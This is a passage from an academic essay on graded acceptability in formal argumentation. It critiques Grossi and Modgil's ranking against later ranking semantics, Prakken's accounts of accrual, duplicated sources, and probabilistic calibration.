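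It also follows that, in the grounded ranking of a finite framework, an argument never ties with or outranks one with fewer attackers. Better defenses can at most make the two incomparable.

Grossi and Modgil suggest that one could refine the ranking by borrowing from the numerical methods, but they leave this for future work. Where two arguments tie, as x and z do, one could compare the ranks of their attackers. Since u ranks below y, x would then move above z. Such a refinement would bring the ranking closer to the postulates, but it would also give weight to defenders that the graded extensions do not count.

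### Later comparisons and rankings of whole sets

Bonzon and colleagues include the theory in their comparison as "iterated graded defense", in the version that starts from the empty set. In their ten-argument example, it leaves every argument with one unattacked attacker incomparable with every argument that has two attackers, each countered once. They therefore judge that it fails their postulate "attack vs full defense", which requires an argument with only successful defenses to rank above one with a single unanswered attack. The categoriser also fails this postulate.

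They also ran the methods on 10,000 graphs resembling online debates and 9,460 other random graphs. Most methods differed from one another in how they ordered less than 10 percent of pairs of arguments. They left out the graded ranking because partial rankings are hard to compare with total ones. It is therefore still unclear how often the graded ranking leaves arguments incomparable in graphs of realistic size, which matters to anyone who wants to use it to make decisions.

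Other work ranks whole sets of arguments before ranking individual arguments. In 2021 Skiba and colleagues defined rankings of sets by how close each comes to being an extension. In the version for admissibility, a set ranks above another if its internal attacks are a proper subset of the other's. If the internal attacks are the same, the set whose undefended members are a proper subset of the other's ranks higher. Like Grossi and Modgil, Skiba and colleagues relax Dung's conditions of conflict-freeness and defense. But they use Dung's original defense function and compare which attacks occur, whereas Grossi and Modgil count the attacks on each argument.

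Bengel, Buraglio and colleagues (2024), in *An Extension-Based Argument-Ranking Semantics*, turn such rankings of sets into rankings of arguments. They borrow a method from economics for judging individuals by the success of the groups they belong to. They first count how many of the top-ranked sets contain each argument. If two arguments tie, they count again among the sets of the next rank, and so on.

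Their example is a chain a → b → c in which c and a fourth argument, d, also attack each other. The complete extensions are {a}, {a, c} and {a, d}. The argument a belongs to all three, c and d to one each, and b to none. The next-ranked sets are the empty set and {d}, which puts d ahead of c. The final order is a, d, c, b. Skiba and colleagues had ranked each argument by the best set that contains it, which leaves a, c and d tied above b.

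Bengel and colleagues prove that their method always ranks sceptically justified arguments above those only credulously justified, and these above rejected ones. They know of no other ranking with this property, and they do not discuss graded acceptability among the alternatives.

The graded ranking lacks the property, as their own example shows. Under the preferred semantics, it also puts a first and d second, but it leaves b and c incomparable. At ℓ = 2 and m = n = 1, the only preferred extension is {a, c, d}, which excludes b. At grade 222, it is {a, b, d}, which excludes c because c has two attackers and neither faces two counter-attacks. A user who wants a finer version of Dung's verdicts has reason to prefer the method of Bengel and colleagues here. In the graded ranking, Dung's standard is one among many, so an argument that fails it can make up for this by meeting others.

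## What counting means when arguments have content

ASPIC+ supplies the content that Dung left out. Its arguments are trees that lead from premises to a conclusion through rules. Some rules are deductive, and others are *defeasible*, meaning that they allow exceptions. One argument attacks another by contradicting one of its premises or defeasible conclusions, or by *undercutting* it, that is, giving a reason why one of its defeasible rules does not apply.

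Many of the defeasible rules come from argument schemes, the stock patterns of reasoning that the philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued. Under one scheme, if an expert in a field asserts something within that field, then it is presumably true. Each scheme has critical questions, such as whether the expert is reliable, that suggest counter-arguments. Grossi and Modgil use such schemes to check whether their way of counting makes sense for arguments about real subjects.

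### Two sources against one

Grossi and Modgil's main example is an invented dispute over whether removing President Assad from power would bring democracy to Syria. Argument B is that it would, because Tony Blair says so and is in a position to know. Argument K is that it would not, on the authority of an institute at King's College London. Argument U has the same conclusion as K, but on the authority of a United Nations working group. B and K attack each other, and so do B and U. A fourth argument, V, is for invading Syria and contains B, so K and U attack V as well.

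Dung's theory gives two preferred extensions, {B, V} and {K, U}, and no reason to choose between them. Grade 112 (ℓ = 1, m = 1, n = 2) requires every attacker to have at least two counter-attackers, and this requirement distinguishes the two sides.

- The only attacker of K is B, and both K and U attack B. So {K, U} defends K, and it defends U in the same way.
- The attackers of B are K and U, and nothing except B attacks either of them. So no set can defend B at this grade, and V fails for the same reason.

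The only 112-preferred extension is {K, U}. Grossi and Modgil say that K and U *accrue*, meaning that each strengthens the other in support of their shared conclusion.

Suppose k sources deny a claim and l sources assert it, with k greater than l, and each source's argument attacks every argument on the other side. In the grounded ranking, a denial passes a standard exactly when the standard's m is greater than l, and an assertion passes exactly when m is greater than k. The denials rank higher because more sources make them, regardless of who those sources are.

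In the earlier version of the example, from Grossi and Modgil's 2015 paper, an institute for war studies and the Arab League deny the claim, and only the United Nations asserts it. In the later article, the United Nations is on the other side. The graph is the same in both versions, so the majority wins both times.

### Weak reasons that win together

Whether this is accrual depends on what accrual is supposed to do. In the hard case, each of two reasons loses on its own but the two win together. Verheij (1995), in *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation*, argued that such cases occur and that a theory needs groups of arguments that defeat other groups. Pollock had found the idea natural and then rejected it.

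Henry Prakken's 2005 paper *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* showed why the obvious way to add accrual to Dung's theory fails. Suppose C defeats A and B individually, and the combined argument A+B defeats C. Intuitively, A+B should win. But A and B are parts of A+B, and an argument that defeats a part defeats the whole, so C also defeats A+B. Because A+B and C defeat each other, A+B is not sceptically justified under grounded or preferred semantics.

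Grossi and Modgil cite this paper as an argument that accrual is incompatible with Dung's theory, and they say that their own results "partially" challenge it. Prakken's conclusion was narrower, and he went on to model accrual inside Dung's framework by labelling each conclusion with the premises behind it. C, the argument for the opposite conclusion, can then no longer defeat A or B separately. A special rule combines the labelled conclusions, and C has to be weighed against the combination.

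Graded acceptability does not handle Prakken's case. Grossi and Modgil allow the arrows in a graph to stand for *defeats*, which are attacks that succeed once the strengths of the two arguments have been compared. If Blair's argument, B, is stronger than K and U individually, then B defeats both and neither defeats B. B is therefore undefeated and ranks at the top, and adding a hundred more denials, each weaker than B, would not change its rank. Grossi and Modgil acknowledge that explicit preferences take precedence over the counting, so their form of accrual can break a tie between arguments of equal or unknown strength but cannot overturn a preference. They also concede in the 2015 paper that the theory does not capture other features of accrual.

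Prakken also proposed three principles that any account of accrual should satisfy.

1. Reasons are sometimes weaker together than apart. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, while rain on a hot day is pleasant.
2. Once reasons have been combined, they no longer count separately. Otherwise a single reason could win an argument that the combination loses.
3. Flawed reasons do not enter the combination.

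Counting violates the first principle, because an extra denial never lowers the rank of the others. The second principle has no counterpart, because K and U are never combined into one argument. The third holds only at some grades. When m = 1, one unanswered objection excludes a witness. At grade 222, however, the grounded extension contains both an argument and an unattacked argument that undercuts it. Grossi and Modgil defend this by arguing that the objection is itself uncertain, so some confidence in its target may remain. That is reasonable for a single argument, but it also lets a discredited witness count as a defender.

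Prakken's later work moves further from counting. In *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (2019), he collects the arguments for each conclusion into a set, leaves out those with a successful undercutter or a rejected part, and compares the sets by a preference that the modeler supplies. His more recent restatement, *Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, includes an example with two arguments for p and one against it. Under one preference, each argument for p is too weak alone but the pair wins. Under the reverse preference, each would win alone but the pair loses. Because the number of arguments on each side is the same in both cases, a rule that only counts arguments could not give both results.

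The drawback is that someone has to rank sets of arguments, and this ranking is the kind of outside information Grossi and Modgil wanted to avoid.

### The same premise or different premises

Where an argument is attacked also causes problems for counting. In another of Grossi and Modgil's examples, an objection O is that Blair's word should not be trusted, because the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war said he had lied. A reply, R₁, is that the inquiry's report did not use the word "lie". R₁ attacks O's premise P, that the inquiry said Blair had lied, and P attacks R₁ back. A second reply, R₂, is based on another reading of the report and attacks the same premise.

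Blair's argument B fails at grade 112 when R₁ is the only reply, because O then has only one attacker. B passes once R₂ is added. P now has two attackers, so R₁ and R₂ defend each other as well as B, and {B, R₁, R₂} is the only 112-preferred extension.

Suppose we replace R₂ with a reply S that attacks a different premise of O, the premise Q that Chilcot is an expert on the matter, and that Q attacks S back. O still has two attackers, but only R₁ attacks P and only S attacks Q. At grade 112, then, neither reply is acceptable, and B loses both its defenders. Under the preferred semantics, S makes no difference to B at any grade with n ≥ m and ℓ ≥ m.

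This seems backwards, because an objection that needs two premises is weaker when both are in doubt than when two critics dispute the same one. Dung's preferred extensions reflect this difference. B belongs to one of two extensions when both replies concern P, and to three of four when one concerns P and the other Q, because O survives only if both its premises do. The graded ranking depends on whether an argument belongs to *every* extension at a given grade, so the increase from one in two to three in four does not affect it.

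Even a second reply to the same premise does not always raise B in both of Grossi and Modgil's rankings, though they suggest that it does. It does if nothing attacks the replies, as with a1 and a2. With P's counter-attacks included, the two versions of B tie in the grounded ranking, because in both versions B fails whenever m = 1 and passes whenever m is higher.

Under the preferred semantics the two versions are incomparable. At ℓ = 2 and m = n = 1, the version with one reply passes, because B, O, P and R₁ can all be accepted together, each attacked once from within the set. In the version with two replies, accepting P alongside R₁ also brings in R₂. P then has two attackers inside the set, which ℓ = 2 rules out, so the two sides again cannot be accepted together, and B belongs to only one of the two preferred extensions.

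### Copies and paraphrases

A more practical problem is that an argument can be repeated. One denial and one assertion that attack each other form the same graph as the Nixon example, and no ranking based on the graph can place one above the other. If a second source copies the denial, the graph becomes that of the Syria example, and the denials outrank the assertion although nobody has learned anything new.

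ASPIC+ gives only slight protection. It identifies an argument by its premises and rules, so a word-for-word repetition adds nothing to the graph. But "source X says so" and "source Y says so" are different premises, even if Y got the story from X.

The same thing happens in pure logic. Grossi and Modgil take four formulas, all equally credible: a, b, "not both a and b", and "not a". Three maximal sets of these are consistent:

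- a and b
- a and "not both a and b"
- b, "not both a and b" and "not a"

At grade 112, only the third set survives. It contains two arguments against a, one that states "not a" and one that derives it from the other two formulas. Each of the other sets has only one argument against the premise "not a".

If we now add the formula "a and a", which means the same as a, either of the first two sets can include it, and each then has two counter-attackers for every argument that attacks it. All three positions then pass grade 112, so "not a" loses its advantage. Adding a second way to write a has undone a result that was supposed to reflect the weight of reasons.

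Prakken's 2005 paper uses undercutting arguments to deal with dependent sources. In its example, Andy, Bob, Carl and Derek testify that p is true, while Emily and Fanny testify that p is false. But Andy and Derek conferred beforehand, and Fanny has lied as a witness before. Prakken turns these facts into undercutting arguments that remove Andy, Derek and Fanny from the comparison, leaving Bob and Carl against Emily. If Bob and Carl independently confirm what Andy and Derek said, Andy and Derek can be counted again, though their having conferred may still reduce the combined weight of the testimony.

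One could add the same undercutting arguments to a graded framework. At grade 112, Andy, Derek and Fanny would then drop out, and Bob and Carl would prevail over Emily by two to one. So the theory can represent dependence if someone has noticed it and entered it as an argument. Prakken then supposes that Emily's testimony outweighs the other two combined. Her argument can prevail in a graded framework too if explicit preferences place it above each of theirs, because it then defeats both and neither defeats it.

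*Joint Attacks and Accrual in Argumentation Frameworks*, by Bikakis, Cohen and colleagues, draws a related distinction between arguments that attack jointly and arguments that attack separately. Grossi and Modgil count only separate attacks.

### Strength against what?

In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* (2021), Prakken complains more broadly that researchers who study degrees of acceptability rarely explain what kind of strength they are measuring. He distinguishes three kinds. *Logical* strength is how well an argument supports its conclusion, either by itself or given all the other arguments. *Dialectical* strength is how well it stands up in a critical discussion, and *rhetorical* strength is how far it persuades an audience. An argument can gain one kind of strength while losing another. For example, answering an objection before anyone raises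 it may persuade listeners, but it also gives opponents more to attack.

Prakken aims one of his examples at Grossi and Modgil's graded ranking, which prefers an argument with two defenders to an argument with one when each argument has a single attacker. In his example, the one defender cannot be attacked because it uses only deductive rules and premises that are certain, while both of the other defenders rest on premises that someone could challenge. Prakken sees no reason to prefer the argument with two defenders in this case, whichever kind of strength one has in mind.

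In their 2015 paper, Grossi and Modgil assume that the framework represents all the information available for judging its arguments. This offers a partial answer, because if the assumption holds, an objection that nobody has made should not affect the ranking. I think the answer works for abstract graphs, which contain no other information to use.

ASPIC+, however, records which premises and rules are open to challenge, so a ranking that uses only the graph leaves out information the modeler already has.

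In *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, Prakken (2024) develops an alternative that measures an argument's dialectical strength by the number of ways in which new arguments could successfully attack it. He deliberately ignores how many attackers the argument already has, because counting them would reward people for flooding a discussion with objections, including nonsensical ones. His measure violates most of the published postulates for rankings, even the one that ranks unattacked arguments above attacked ones. Prakken takes this as a sign that the postulates rest on intuition, though he grants that it does not prove his own approach right.

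Flooding matters more when machines supply the arguments, since a language model can easily write fifty versions of one objection. Prakken hopes his model will help people evaluate artificial arguing agents such as ChatGPT.

### From a ranking to a probability

Someone who asks a machine about a contested claim usually wants to know how likely the claim is to be true. A source of probabilities is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70 percent of the claims it gives a 70 percent probability turn out to be true. Grossi and Modgil do not claim in either paper that the graded ranking is calibrated, and the Syria example shows why the ranking alone could not provide calibrated probabilities.

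Suppose that the claim about democracy is as likely to be true as false before anyone speaks, and that the sources make their errors independently. The probability that the two deniers are right then depends on facts outside the graph:

| Assumption about the sources | Probability that the denial is true |
|---|---|
| All three are right 70 percent of the time | 70 percent |
| The same, but one denier merely copied the other | 50 percent |
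| The deniers are right 60 percent of the time, the asserter 95 percent | about 11 percent |

The graph, and therefore the ranking, is the same in every row.

A ranking also lacks the structure of a probability. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, but at grade 333 the grounded extension contains all four arguments in the example, including those for and against the claim. A numerical score does not solve the problem either, since the categoriser gives each denial about 0.71 and the assertion about 0.41, and the scores of one denial and the assertion add up to more than 1. Where the graded ranking leaves two arguments incomparable, it does not determine which deserves more confidence.

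One could try to calibrate the ranking by collecting disputes whose answers are known and recording how often the higher-ranked side was right. The resulting frequencies would apply only to disputes with similar sources. For example, two-to-one majorities among independent laboratories would need to be recorded separately from those among websites that copy each other.

Grossi and Modgil present the theory as a contribution to formal frameworks that suit both computational and human argumentation, and they cite a 2010 experiment by Rahwan and colleagues as a sign that it matches how people reason. But that experiment compared unattacked arguments with defended ones. It does not show whether people give extra weight to a second source or discount a copy, or whether their confidence matches how often they are right.
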